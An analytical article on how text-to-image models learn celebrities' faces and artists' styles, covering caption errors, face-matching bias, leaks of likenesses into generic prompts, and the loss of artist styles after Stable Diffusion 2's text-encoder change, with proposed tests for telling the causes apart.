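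The models tended to produce better likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, and similarity to the real photograph ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, so fame accounted for 13 to 28 per cent of the variation. Page views are only a rough substitute for the number of training pictures, because the counts date from January 2026, long after the developers had trained these models, and someone can have a popular Wikipedia page but few captioned photographs.

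The altered names don't seem to have produced the faces of the famous people whose names they resemble. If they had, their pictures would have been more consistent than those for randomly assembled names. In SDXL they were slightly less consistent, with an average dispersion of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for 100 random names. A few altered names could still have been too close to the original without this showing in the average.

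A test without reference photographs also can't show whether the model has learned the right face. If many captions put a film director's name on photographs of the leading actor, a model might draw the actor whenever the prompt contains the director's name. The faces would be consistent and, unless the actor's own name were also in the dataset, distinctive, so the test would wrongly suggest that the model had learned the director's face. Comparing the generated images with a photograph of the director would reveal the mistake. Anyone checking the effects of wrong captions therefore needs both kinds of test.

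### Why Flux draws celebrities less faithfully

The SDXL models generally reproduced celebrities' faces better than the Flux models did. With the actress Casey Wilson, for example, the similarity between the generated face and her photograph was above 0.37 for both SDXL models and below 0.07 for both Flux models, which drew generic faces.

Recaptioning or name removal remains only a possible explanation, which Alper and colleagues report as informal speculation by users.

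Other differences between the models could also be responsible. Flux and SDXL use different text encoders. In the imitation study, the threshold for politicians rose from 234 to 369 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 (again without averaging over subsets), which Verma and colleagues attribute mainly to the new text encoder. The developers of Flux may also have trained it on fewer pictures of celebrities, or tuned it towards a polished look that makes faces more alike.

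Recaptioning doesn't have to remove names, as the methods in *Lens* and *Z-Image* show. Identifying the cause in Flux would require seeing its captions.

The test results for Flux in the table are weaker because Flux models produce less varied pictures in general. Four similar faces are therefore less reliable evidence that the model knows the person. Dispersion alone predicted 55 per cent of the variation in likeness for SDXL but only 22 and 14 per cent for the two Flux models.

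### Weaker measurements for some groups

All of these tests depend on software that compares faces, which doesn't work equally well for everyone. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate how closely SDXL's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled their photographs, then compared the ratings with the software's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.56 overall but varied widely between groups.

| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
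|---|---|
| White | 0.74 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

With only 100 people divided among these groups, the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large enough to affect an audit. If a model scores lower for Asian celebrities, it may have learned their faces less well, or the software may be failing to recognise good likenesses. A builder who wants to compare groups also needs human ratings, preferably from people familiar with the faces.

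Dispersion and centroid similarity also predicted likeness less well for some groups. In Flux1-Dev, they explained 44 per cent of the variation in likeness for men but only 15 per cent for women. In SDXL, they explained 60 per cent for White people and 39 per cent for Black people, although the comparison included only 65 Black people.

SDXL's score for separating real names from altered ones followed a different pattern. It was highest for Black people, at 0.96, and slightly higher for women than for men. This may be because altering a name can change the origin it suggests. For example, "Remo Ruffini" became "Remco Ruffin", which replaces an Italian first name with a Dutch one. The model might then generate different faces even if it has learned neither name. Matching the altered names to the real ones by sex and origin, as well as spelling, would make the control more reliable.

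### Refusals and reference pictures in newer systems

*NAMESAKES* and the imitation study cover models from 2024 or earlier. Testing newer systems is harder because the picture a user receives may depend on more than what the generator learned in training.

Many commercial systems refuse some requests for images of real people. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested 14 generators on protected characters, logos and celebrities, and counted refusals separately from recognisable likenesses. In 56 attempts to generate the actor Daniel Craig, the systems refused 7 times and produced a recognisable likeness 19 times. The other 30 attempts produced pictures in which a detector didn't recognise him.

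A refusal doesn't show whether the underlying model has learned the face, so a tester should leave refusals out when calculating the success rate. For Craig, that gives 19 out of 49, or 39 per cent, instead of 34 per cent. Even this figure doesn't show how many of the models have learned his face, because the test used several kinds of prompt and a vision-language model judged the results without comparing face embeddings. Some systems may also alter a prompt or steer the picture away from a real person's likeness without telling the user.

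*Unify-Agent* (Chen, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator that checks whether it has enough information about a subject, such as what a person looks like. If it doesn't, it searches for text and pictures and uses them to write a more detailed prompt. On 2,462 prompts about rare identities and other little-known subjects, it scored 73.2 out of 100, more than 22 points above the model it was built on. In a preliminary test on 200 prompts about characters, scenes and objects, giving the original model two reference pictures helped considerably more than giving it background text.

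A system like this could draw a correct portrait of someone who appears nowhere in its training data. It could also draw the wrong person if the search returned a mislabelled photograph, so a caption error on the web can still cause a mistake after training. A tester has to switch off both the search and the prompt rewriting to find out what the generator itself has learned. If the system doesn't allow that, the tester can learn only what the whole system will draw.

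## Finding out why famous faces appear without being asked for

A generator that has learned a famous face may draw it for a prompt that names nobody. In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called Katje describes making pictures of story characters with Gemini and then asking what it recognised in them. The answer was that one woman shared some features with the actress Jennifer Lawrence. Katje tried more pictures, asking "Is she like someone famous?", and Lawrence's name came up regularly, even for a face with dark skin. Katje also uploaded a photograph of a friend seen from behind and asked for a view from the front. The invented face again resembled Lawrence, and for a while the system blocked edits to the picture. One respondent blamed the number of celebrity pictures in the training data.

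This is only an anecdote. The name came from Gemini, and the later question prompted it to name somebody. Nobody compared the faces with photographs of Lawrence or checked how often Gemini gives her name when shown a stranger's face.

If the likeness was real, several faults could have caused it, and they need different repairs. Better captions won't help much if the cause is one photograph repeated thousands of times in the training data. No published study appears to have counted the recognisable people that a generator draws for generic prompts and traced them to the captions of their training pictures. The available evidence is on related questions, mostly from generators released between 2022 and 2024.

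### Many pictures under vague captions

The cause most closely tied to captions is missing names, as in the red-dress example, where many captions for pictures of an actress didn't name her. How often her face then appears depends on how broad the prompt is. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures with captions close to "a beautiful woman", and 2,000 of them show the same actress. A model that reproduced its data faithfully would draw her 0.2 per cent of the time, or about once in 500 attempts, and few users would notice. Far fewer pictures have captions close to "woman arriving at the Oscars", and the same few dozen people appear in many of them, so one actress could easily make up several per cent. Vague captions can therefore explain a famous face in a narrow setting, but they don't fully explain one that keeps appearing for the broadest prompts, so something else must also be narrowing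 the range of faces the model produces.

A face that leaks in this way should vary in pose, age and clothing, because the model learned it from many different photographs. If the training data is public, an auditor can also collect the 5,000 or so training pictures whose captions are closest to the prompt, find the share that show the actress but don't name her in the caption, and compare it with her share of the generated pictures. Searching only these pictures avoids most of the false matches that make a search of the whole dataset unreliable. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, the auditor should expect only about 0.05 false matches.

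If the actress's share of the outputs is similar to her share of the training pictures, the captions are enough to explain why she appears without being asked for. They aren't enough if she appears in 0.2 per cent of the training pictures and 10 per cent of the outputs.

### Descriptions that fit one person

Some prompts name nobody but describe a person so closely that only one person fits. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested about 300 such descriptions of famous people in ten professions. GPT-4 wrote them, describing Usain Bolt, for example, as a Jamaican sprinter with several Olympic gold medals who was the fastest man ever timed. Six generators each drew four pictures per description, and face-recognition software compared these with five reference pictures of the person.

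The table gives the success rates of three Stable Diffusion models for eight of the professions. (The paper's own table gives the other two the same label.)

| Profession | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 61% | 76% | 78% |
| Actors | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Athletes | 60% | 60% | 63% |
| Singers | 50% | 36% | 72% |
| Artists | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Scientists | 40% | 55% | 45% |
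| Poets | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Musicians | 25% | 33% | 33% |

Midjourney reached 80 per cent for actors and 72 per cent for politicians, while DALL·E 3 reached 42 and 51 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute DALL·E 3's lower rates largely to OpenAI's stricter privacy rules. Across the six generators, people with more search-engine results were more likely to appear.

With about 30 people per profession, each figure has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The low rates for some professions may also be due more to the reference images than to the models. The list includes Isaac Newton and the eighth-century Chinese poet Li Bai, who lived long before photography, so the software must have compared some outputs with paintings.

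The results show that a model can draw a person without being given the name, but not how often someone gets a famous face by accident, because each description contains clues to a particular person's identity. Steven Spielberg's mentions *Jaws* and *E.T.*, and Michael Jackson's includes "King of Pop". In the mixture formula, nearly every training picture with such a caption shows the same person, so the model should draw that person.

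Much shorter hints can be enough for fictional characters. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. The study tested 50 characters, mainly with Playground v2.5, a 2024 generator. Prompts that named the characters produced about 60 per cent of them, and descriptions of about 60 words without the names still produced about 48 per cent. A vision-language model judged the pictures and was right 82.5 per cent of the time.

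He and colleagues also looked for the words that lead image generators to produce each character. They had GPT-4 list words describing the character's appearance, then ranked the words in several ways. Ranking them by how often they appeared with the character's name in LAION captions worked best. The top five words from this ranking did almost as well as a 60-word description, and the top 20 did better. Rankings based on text-only collections were mostly less effective.

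This link to captions matters because every caption counted contained the name. A caption such as "Mario, the video game plumber" is correct and complete, but it also teaches the model to connect "plumber" with Mario. In the same way, "Jennifer Lawrence in a red dress at the Oscars" teaches the model to connect red dresses and the Oscars with Lawrence. Her name is a better clue to her face than the dress is, but including it doesn't remove the association with the dress.

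The evidence that generators produce real people from descriptions of their looks alone is weaker. Fraser (2026), in *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to produce Marilyn Monroe with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from phrases such as "platinum blonde", "beauty mark" and "1950s Hollywood glamour". Only 9 of the first 111 pictures came close, although Monroe is about as easy to describe as any celebrity. Fraser chose the successful pictures by eye and used face software to compare the outputs with one another instead of with photographs of Monroe.

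When a description causes the likeness, the person's other trademarks usually appear too, such as Monroe's hair and white dress. The likeness should also become rarer as the prompt becomes less detailed.

Rewriting a prompt can make this kind of leak more or less likely. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote prompts containing characters' names, using instructions extracted from DALL·E. The number of characters that appeared fell from about 30 of the 50 to 14. The rewritten prompt for Mario still mentioned a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, and the rewrites that failed to keep a character out contained more of the top LAION words on average than those that succeeded. Adding a negative prompt with the character's name and ten trigger words reduced the number further, to about 4. A negative prompt usually replaces the empty text in the guidance formula, so the software pushes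 the picture away from whatever the negative prompt describes.

### First names and other associations

A prompt may contain part of a famous name by coincidence. Someone who types "a photo of Jennifer on a beach" might get an image of Jennifer Lawrence or Jennifer Aniston, even if they meant neither.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder gives a reason to expect this. The encoder, CLIP, processes a prompt from left to right, so the numbers it produces for a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. It therefore produces the same numbers for "Jennifer" in "a photo of Jennifer Lawrence" and "a photo of Jennifer Smith". During training, the denoiser receives those numbers with pictures of every Jennifer whose caption begins "a photo of Jennifer". If famous Jennifers make up a large share of those pictures, the first name alone should favour their faces. Flux's main text encoder, T5,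 also uses the words that come after, so a surname can change the numbers for the first name. A shared first name may therefore have less effect in Flux when the prompt includes a different surname.

Experiments support parts of this explanation. In *MagicNaming*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took the numbers that SDXL's text encoders produce for a celebrity's name and inserted them into other prompts. The celebrity's face appeared in the new scene, and the image still followed the rest of the prompt. The numbers at the name's position therefore seem to carry most of the information about the face, so other text that produces similar numbers there might also produce the face.

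Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, generated pictures from the encoded form of one token at a time, mainly with Flux. In 89 per cent of cases, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the whole thing the phrase described. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was sufficient. They also tested 15,950 pairs of separate items within prompts, and one item affected the other in about 11 per cent of them. In "a pool by a table", for example, "pool" came to mean a pool table.

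Neither study tested shared first names. In the bridge example, "Gate" already carried information from the words around it, but "Jennifer on a beach" has no famous surname to supply such information. Two other results suggest that loose resemblances between names have little effect. In experiments by He and colleagues, even slightly misspelled names generally failed to produce the characters. Alper and colleagues used altered names such as "Georg Clowney", which didn't seem to produce the famous people either, but most of these differed from the originals in both first name and surname, so they don't show what happens when the first name stays the same.

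A sign of this cause is that a famous face appears with one first name but is much rarer with another name that suggests the same sex, age and origin.

### Shop templates that include a person

The leaked face doesn't have to belong to a celebrity. Some print-on-demand T-shirt templates show a person wearing the shirt. The caption describes the product and the design but not the person, so the model learns the person's face as part of what a T-shirt looks like.

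Yarkoni and Livni (2025), in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the face of a real model. They traced several people in the generated pictures to photographs online, including a man whom a magazine had identified by name in 2018. Some pictures showed only a torso, but a tattoo or a distinctive pose could still identify the person. In one case, the model copied a tattoo from one photograph into a picture whose other parts came from elsewhere.

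Yarkoni and Livni also tried product phrases that had worked in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three models from 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some recognisable templates, but fewer than the older model. With "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", Midjourney 6.1 produced pictures that closely resembled the source, while version 4 had made almost exact copies. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem persisted in newer models but not how often it occurs.

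A template can also spread to products that its captions never named. To test this, Yarkoni and Livni photographed a coffee mug in three places in their laboratory and covered it with 18 patterns, making 54 pictures. They trained Stable Diffusion further on these, with captions such as "Floral Coffee Mug". When they asked for a "Tea Cup", the backgrounds all blended the laboratory scenes or at least shared their colours and textures. This is direct evidence of leakage under controlled conditions, but it concerns backgrounds in a small training set, not faces in a large one. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, a T-shirt background also appeared for "Tank Top", but shops sometimes use one photograph for several products, so the training data may already have paired that background with tank tops.

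Template leaks are the easiest kind to recognise, because the pose, lighting and background hardly change when the design does. A reverse image search may find the original photograph. Comparing outputs only with a gallery of celebrities would miss most of these leaks, because the people in the photographs are rarely famous.

### Default images

An image generator always returns a picture, even when it can't interpret the prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) tested Midjourney 6.1 with 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names such as "Kirk Kirkson", misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Unrelated prompts often produced nearly the same picture, which the researchers call a default image. One of the ten they identified was a portrait of a woman with a bird on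 her head in place of a hat.

Part of the similarity probably came from the experiment, because every picture started from the same random noise. If the prompt gives the denoiser almost no information, the noise determines nearly everything, so the same noise produces much the same picture. When the noise changed, one prompt gave different default images that shared only some of their subjects.

The researchers then studied 757,728 pictures that people had made with short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025, most of them generated from different random noise. Software grouped the pictures that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts had similar words or meanings. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, just under 5 per cent of the total. The ten default images found earlier weren't among them, but some groups seemed to show the same person repeatedly. Most default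 portraits of humans showed women. The study describes no comparison with photographs of real people, so these faces might belong to celebrities, blend several people or resemble nobody in particular.

In theory, a prompt that contains no information should produce a random sample of everything the model was trained on, which would be extremely varied. Recurring portraits mean that something has reduced this variety.

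Default images are an unlikely cause of a celebrity's face appearing for the prompt "a woman at a film premiere", because the model has learned every word in it. Simonen and colleagues found that familiar words in a longer prompt usually override unfamiliar ones. A writer who types only the name of an invented heroine is more likely to get a default face. A default face also appears for unrelated nonsense prompts and disappears when the writer adds a clear description.

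### Loss of variety after the main training

Two common steps after the main training can make faces more alike, whatever the captions contained. The first is preference tuning. Developers train a reward model to predict which pictures people will like, then adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher scores. If they also penalise it for moving too far from the original model, the ideal result is

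p_tuned(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × exp(R(x, c) / β)

R is the score for picture x with prompt c, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores the face of the actress with a 0.2 per cent share highly, and the exponential term is 20 times as large for her pictures as the average for the others. Her share then rises to about 4 per cent, or one picture in 26. The captions put her face into the mixture and the tuning made it common, so both explanations can be true.

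In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that models tuned with earlier methods tended to draw similar faces, styles and layouts even when the prompts described different ones. They blame biases in the reward models. To measure the loss of variety, they built a test of 3,200 prompts, 800 of them about people's identities.

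The bias can favour particular kinds of people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, a widely used reward model, made faces more attractive and noticeably younger and more female. In another experiment, adjusting the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score for "a photo of an unattractive face" could also make the face more attractive. Neither experiment showed that a real person's face became more common, but a generator that mostly draws attractive young women will produce more faces that could be mistaken for an actress's.

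Fraser's later experiments crudely illustrate how selection can make one face dominate. Fraser repeatedly picked the outputs that looked most like Monroe and trained the model further on them. The final set had 52 pictures. After four rounds, the prompt "portrait of a woman, studio photography" often produced women who resembled her. The extra training used no photographs of Monroe and no captions with her name.

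The second step is distillation, which trains a model to imitate a slower one in far fewer generation steps. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) found that distilled models produce less varied pictures than the originals but still contain the same concepts. The first generation steps largely determine how varied the pictures are, and letting the slower model do the first step restored much of the variety. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) also found surprisingly little variety in repeated pictures from two fast models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux Schnell. They increased the variety by optimising the starting noise, without changing the models.

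Both results suggest that a distilled model can still generate many different faces but rarely does so from ordinary random noise. If a face keeps appearing in SDXL-Turbo but is rare in SDXL, distillation is a more likely cause than the captions.

### Likenesses that arise by chance

Some generated faces will resemble a celebrity even if the model has never seen that person. There are thousands of famous people, and a match with any of them can look like a leak. Suppose face-matching software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. That sounds safe, but if it compares one generated face with a gallery of 10,000 celebrities, the chance of at least one false match is

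1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

A tester who generated 1,000 pictures of invented people would therefore find a celebrity match for about 95 of them. This assumes the comparisons are independent and the gallery has one photograph per person. The table shows how the result changes with gallery size and software accuracy. The largest gallery is the size of the celebrity collection that Zhao and colleagues assembled from LAION.

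| False matches per comparison | 1,000 celebrities | 10,000 celebrities | 42,000 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 98.5% |

The real rate is likely to be higher for generated faces, because generators draw a narrow range of people, and two young women of the same ethnic origin are easier to confuse than two people chosen at random. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a 2025 model from the image company Freepik. It found that 86.5 per cent showed people with lighter skin, and raters placed 74 per cent in a younger age group. The prompts asked for equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people and described many kinds of looks, good and bad, so they alone don't explain the narrow range.

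The people who spot likenesses are another source of error. A viewer compares each face with every celebrity they can remember, and is more likely to post a striking resemblance than an unremarkable face. A vision-language model asked which famous person a face resembles may also name someone when the resemblance is slight.

A tester can measure the chance rate directly by comparing the generated faces with two galleries of the same size, one of celebrities and a control gallery of people who weren't in the training data. The galleries should match in age, sex and ethnic origin, and have the same number and quality of photographs per person. They should also match in attractiveness, since both celebrities and generated faces tend to be better-looking than average. Models and actors who first became known after the developer collected the data would be useful in the control gallery.

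If m is the share of generated faces that match a celebrity and q is the share that match someone in the control gallery, then

share with a real likeness = (m − q) / (1 − q)

If m is 15 per cent and q is 9.5 per cent, the answer is about 6 per cent. With 1,000 faces for each comparison, the 5.5-point gap between m and q would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so a smaller test could easily miss a leak of this size.

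The tester should also check which celebrities the faces match. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a given celebrity should match only 0.01 of 1,000 varied faces on average, so even three matches with the same actress would be suspicious. But this reasoning fails if the model's faces vary little. If it draws nearly the same woman every time and she happens to look like Lawrence, the software will report hundreds of matches with Lawrence because of a single coincidence. This could explain Katje's experience.

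### A test that could separate the causes

For a full test, the tester would choose generic prompts, such as "a woman at a film premiere", before anyone sees the results, and generate several hundred pictures for each with prompt rewriting switched off. They would then compare the faces with the two galleries and note which people match more often than chance predicts. They would also look for repeated backgrounds and poses, because an unknown T-shirt model wouldn't be in a gallery of celebrities.

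For each recurring face, the tester would then change one thing at a time and generate another few hundred pictures from the same starting noise. The table shows the likely cause for each change that makes the face appear much less often.

| Change | Likely cause if the face becomes rare |
|---|---|
| Remove one descriptive detail at a time | A description that fits one person |
| Replace the first name with a similar one | The first name's associations |
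| Replace a product phrase such as "unisex T-shirt" | A shop template |
| Replace unfamiliar words with a plain description | A default image |
| Use the version from before preference tuning | Preference tuning |
| Let the undistilled model do the first step | Distillation |

Any change to a prompt alters the pictures somewhat, so the tester also needs harmless changes for comparison, such as "film premiere" to "movie premiere". If the face still appears after every change in the table, the most likely explanations are vague captions and a generic face that resembles the celebrity by coincidence. Searching the training pictures whose captions are closest to the prompt can help decide between them. Vague captions are the more likely explanation if the celebrity is common among the unnamed people in those pictures, and coincidence is more likely if she is almost absent.

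Even a close match between the training pictures and the outputs would show only a correlation, but an experiment like the one with the coffee mug could test the cause directly. Researchers could ask a volunteer whose face isn't in the model's training data for 500 varied photographs, mix them with 9,500 pictures of other women, and caption all 10,000 "woman in a red dress". They would train one copy of a public model further on this set, and a second copy on the same pictures with the volunteer's name added to her captions. They would train a third copy with the vague captions, but replace the 500 varied photographs with 500 repeats of a single portrait.

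If the mixture formula is right, about 50 of every 1,000 pictures from the first copy should show the volunteer at ordinary guidance, give or take 14. The second copy should show her less often unless the prompt includes her name, and the third should reproduce the portrait instead of generating new likenesses. Researchers would know in advance whose face to look for, so they would compare each output with only one person, which would almost eliminate chance matches. The main weakness is that she would make up 5 per cent of the extra training data, far more than any celebrity's share of a web dataset, so the experiment could show that vague captions cause leakage but not how much they cause in a large generator.

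Outsiders can do much less with a closed system such as Gemini. They can compare its pictures with the two galleries and vary the prompts, but they can't search its training captions or load the version from before tuning, and they can't always turn off prompt rewriting. For the women Gemini compared to Jennifer Lawrence, they could test whether the likeness is stronger than chance and which words in the prompt produce it. Only Google could check whether the likeness came from training pictures of her whose captions didn't name her.

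## Testing what a model has learned about artists

Testing whether a generator has learned an artist's style is harder than testing whether it has learned a face. A painter may change style several times and share each style with dozens of others, while photographs of one person show the same face. Captions are also less reliable for artists, because the name in a caption can be that of the artist, the seller, the subject or someone who inspired the work.

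### How an artist's name gets attached to the wrong pictures

*Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a search engine that Willison built in 2022 with the writer Andy Baio for the captions of 12,096,835 LAION pictures. Baio used it to count how many pictures came from each website and how many captions named each artist. Fine Art America, which sells prints and posters, supplied 698,000 of the pictures (5.8 per cent), second only to Pinterest.

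A print shop usually has a good reason to name the artist, but its picture may show a framed print above a sofa. The model then learns to associate the frame and the sofa with the artist's name. Some sellers also put their own names on listings for reproductions of old paintings.

Other captions name an artist who didn't make the picture. A fan may truthfully caption a drawing "dragon in the style of" a favourite painter, and a magazine may print a painter's name under a photograph of the painter at work. Of the comic-book artists' names, Baio found Stan Lee's most often. Lee was a writer, so other people drew the comics that carry his name.

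Marketplace names cause a similar problem. The sample had 6,292 pictures from ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with game and film artists, and 2,740 pictures from other sites had "artstation" in their captions. A model can learn the word as a label for polished digital painting, which is why many users added "trending on artstation" to their prompts.

Generated pictures probably worsen the label noise around artists' names. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* that 14.7 per cent of 10,000 Midjourney prompts named one artist and 10.8 per cent named several. When people post such pictures with their prompts, a later web scrape can pair an artist's name with a generated imitation, or several artists' names with a blend unlike any of their own work.

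### Work that circulates without its maker's name

The opposite fault occurs when people repost a painting as "fantasy art" or "dragon wallpaper". These captions are true, but they omit the painter's name, so the model associates the style with general words. As with the unnamed actress in the red dress, a painter who made 8 per cent of the pictures captioned "fantasy art" should influence about 8 per cent of the outputs for that prompt. If very few other captions name the painter, a prompt with their name may produce nothing recognisable. An artist who tested the model only by typing their own name could wrongly conclude that it hadn't learned from their work.

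Copies of the same picture can help restore artists' names missing from captions. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (2024), Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues built a dataset called LAION-Styles by searching LAION captions for artists, art movements and materials. When they found near-identical pictures, they kept one and gave it the labels of all the copies. If one caption called a painting "fantasy art" and another named the painter, the remaining picture got both labels. But one caption with the wrong name is enough to mislabel the picture that remains.

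Captions can't identify a picture's artist if every copy's caption leaves out the name. Somepalli and colleagues found many pictures in their finished dataset that looked strikingly like a given artist's work but whose captions didn't name the artist. The captions alone don't show which of these were by the artist and which were by someone else with a similar style.

### Fifteen captions for Greg Rutkowski

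Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, was one of the artists people named most often in prompts for the first Stable Diffusion models. But only 15 captions in the sample of 12 million pictures mentioned him, while 9,268 mentioned the painter Thomas Kinkade.

Part of the explanation may be that the sample was small. It held about 0.5 per cent of the English pairs used in the first stage of training. If Rutkowski's name was equally common in the rest, the total would be

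15 × (2.32 billion / 12.1 million) ≈ 2,900 captions

Verma and colleagues found an average match rate of 60 per cent. At that rate, about 1,700 of the pictures would show his work, well above their imitation threshold of roughly 210 for modern artists in these models.

But the sample included only pictures that a model had scored at least 6 for attractiveness, and polished fantasy paintings probably scored well. If every picture captioned with his name met that cutoff, the true total would be 15. The estimate of 1,700 would fall to the threshold if his name were about eight times as common in the sample as in the full data. The small sample could therefore explain the puzzle, but the search doesn't show that it does.

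Another possible explanation is the text encoder. The first Stable Diffusion models used OpenAI's CLIP to encode prompts. If many captions in CLIP's training data named Rutkowski, CLIP may have learned to encode his name much like "epic fantasy painting", though nobody outside OpenAI can count those captions because the data is private. The denoiser could then have responded to his name with what it had learned from other people's pictures, just as it drew Thandiwe Newton after training on pictures whose captions spelled her name differently.

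In that case, his name might have worked mainly as shorthand for a genre. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, complained that typing his name into the model's next version no longer produced "an epic medieval scene with magic and dragons", a kind of scene that many painters make.

A tester could separate the genre from the individual style by asking for the same scene with his name and with genre words such as "epic fantasy painting", then comparing both sets of pictures with his real paintings:

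effect of the name = similarity with his name − similarity with genre words

A result near zero would suggest that the name adds little beyond the genre. The scene should be something he rarely paints, such as a modern kitchen, because a subject he often paints, such as a dragon, could raise the similarity regardless of the brushwork. The tester should also try the names of other fantasy painters. If their names produce pictures just as close to his work, the model hasn't learned what distinguishes him from them.

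### The change of text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, created a natural experiment in November 2022 when it replaced the model's text encoder. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says the new model used OpenCLIP, an encoder that LAION developed with the company's support. Users soon complained that artists' names had stopped working in prompts. This is what one would expect if the old encoder had supplied most of what the model had learned about Rutkowski.

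However, besides changing the encoder, Stability AI trained version 2.0 on a different selection of LAION pictures and used an automatic filter to remove adult content. The filter made many mistakes. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". It may also have removed many fantasy paintings, especially those with lightly dressed figures.

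Version 2.1 helps separate the two causes because it kept the new type of encoder but loosened the filter. Stability AI made it by training version 2.0 further on the larger selection, and reported that many old prompts worked again and that the model was much better at various art styles. Some of the earlier loss therefore probably came from the data or from too little training.

Rutkowski's style didn't return, though. Somepalli and colleagues found it in pictures from version 1.4 but not in those from version 2.1.

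| Version | Text encoder | Adult-content filter | Rutkowski's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | OpenAI's CLIP | None | Present, by a style measure |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP | Strict | Missing, according to users |
| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | Looser | Missing, by a style measure |

Somepalli and colleagues, citing a news report by Decrypt, say this is because Stability AI had excluded his work from the training data. They suspect that it did the same with several other artists whose styles were missing, including Ruan Jia and Anton Fadeev. But Artnet News reported that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, disputed claims that the update had removed particular artists' images. According to Artnet News, the update seemed to have removed the ability to ask for an artist by name. The Algorithmic Bridge likewise says that the artworks were still in the data but the new encoder couldn't connect them with the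 names.

Neither account is conclusive. Mostaque knew how the company had made the model, but he had reasons to be careful. Fortune (2022) reported that he was less willing to discuss whether the company had made the changes affecting artists and celebrities to avoid legal action. Stability AI's two announcements don't mention removing artists.

The encoder explanation is plausible but easy to overstate, because an encoder that has rarely seen a name can still give it distinct numbers, and the denoiser can learn which pictures go with them. This is harder if the encoder gives many unfamiliar names similar numbers, because the denoiser then learns a mixture of those artists' work. The model would first lose the ability to imitate painters with few captions, but would still imitate Georges Seurat, as version 2.1 did well. The pattern that Somepalli and colleagues read as deliberate removal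 could therefore have arisen without anyone removing a particular artist.

The most direct test would be to train two denoisers on the same pictures and captions, one with each encoder. Textual inversion needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and searches for the input numbers that lead it to best reproduce a set of pictures. A researcher could try this on version 2.1 with Rutkowski's paintings, then with those of a similar painter who began publishing after 2022. If the model reproduced Rutkowski's style much better, it had probably learned that style and lost only the connection to his name.

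### Measuring style

Somepalli and colleagues define style as the overall characteristics of a picture that people associate with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushwork and composition. Their software, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares two lists the way a CLIP score does.

The researchers started with an existing CLIP model and trained it further on LAION-Styles, which has 511,921 pictures and 3,840 labels. The training taught the model to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures that shared a label, and for flipped, rotated or resized versions of the same picture. Training for object recognition often also blurs pictures or changes their colours, but the researchers avoided this because it would have taught the model to ignore style.

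"Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models" tested CSD, its software for comparing artistic styles, on about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art collection. For each test picture, the software looked for the most similar picture in the rest of the collection. The two were by the same artist 64.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for ordinary CLIP and 0.09 per cent for guessing. Most of the errors were between artists from the same movement. The software confused Claude Monet with fellow landscape painters Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, and Pablo Picasso with Georges Braque. A picture can therefore score as highly similar to Monet's work because it is an Impressionist landscape, even if it doesn't resemble his style in particular.

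People without training in art aren't much help as a check. In a survey, 30 of them had to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth. CSD and most of the other software did better.

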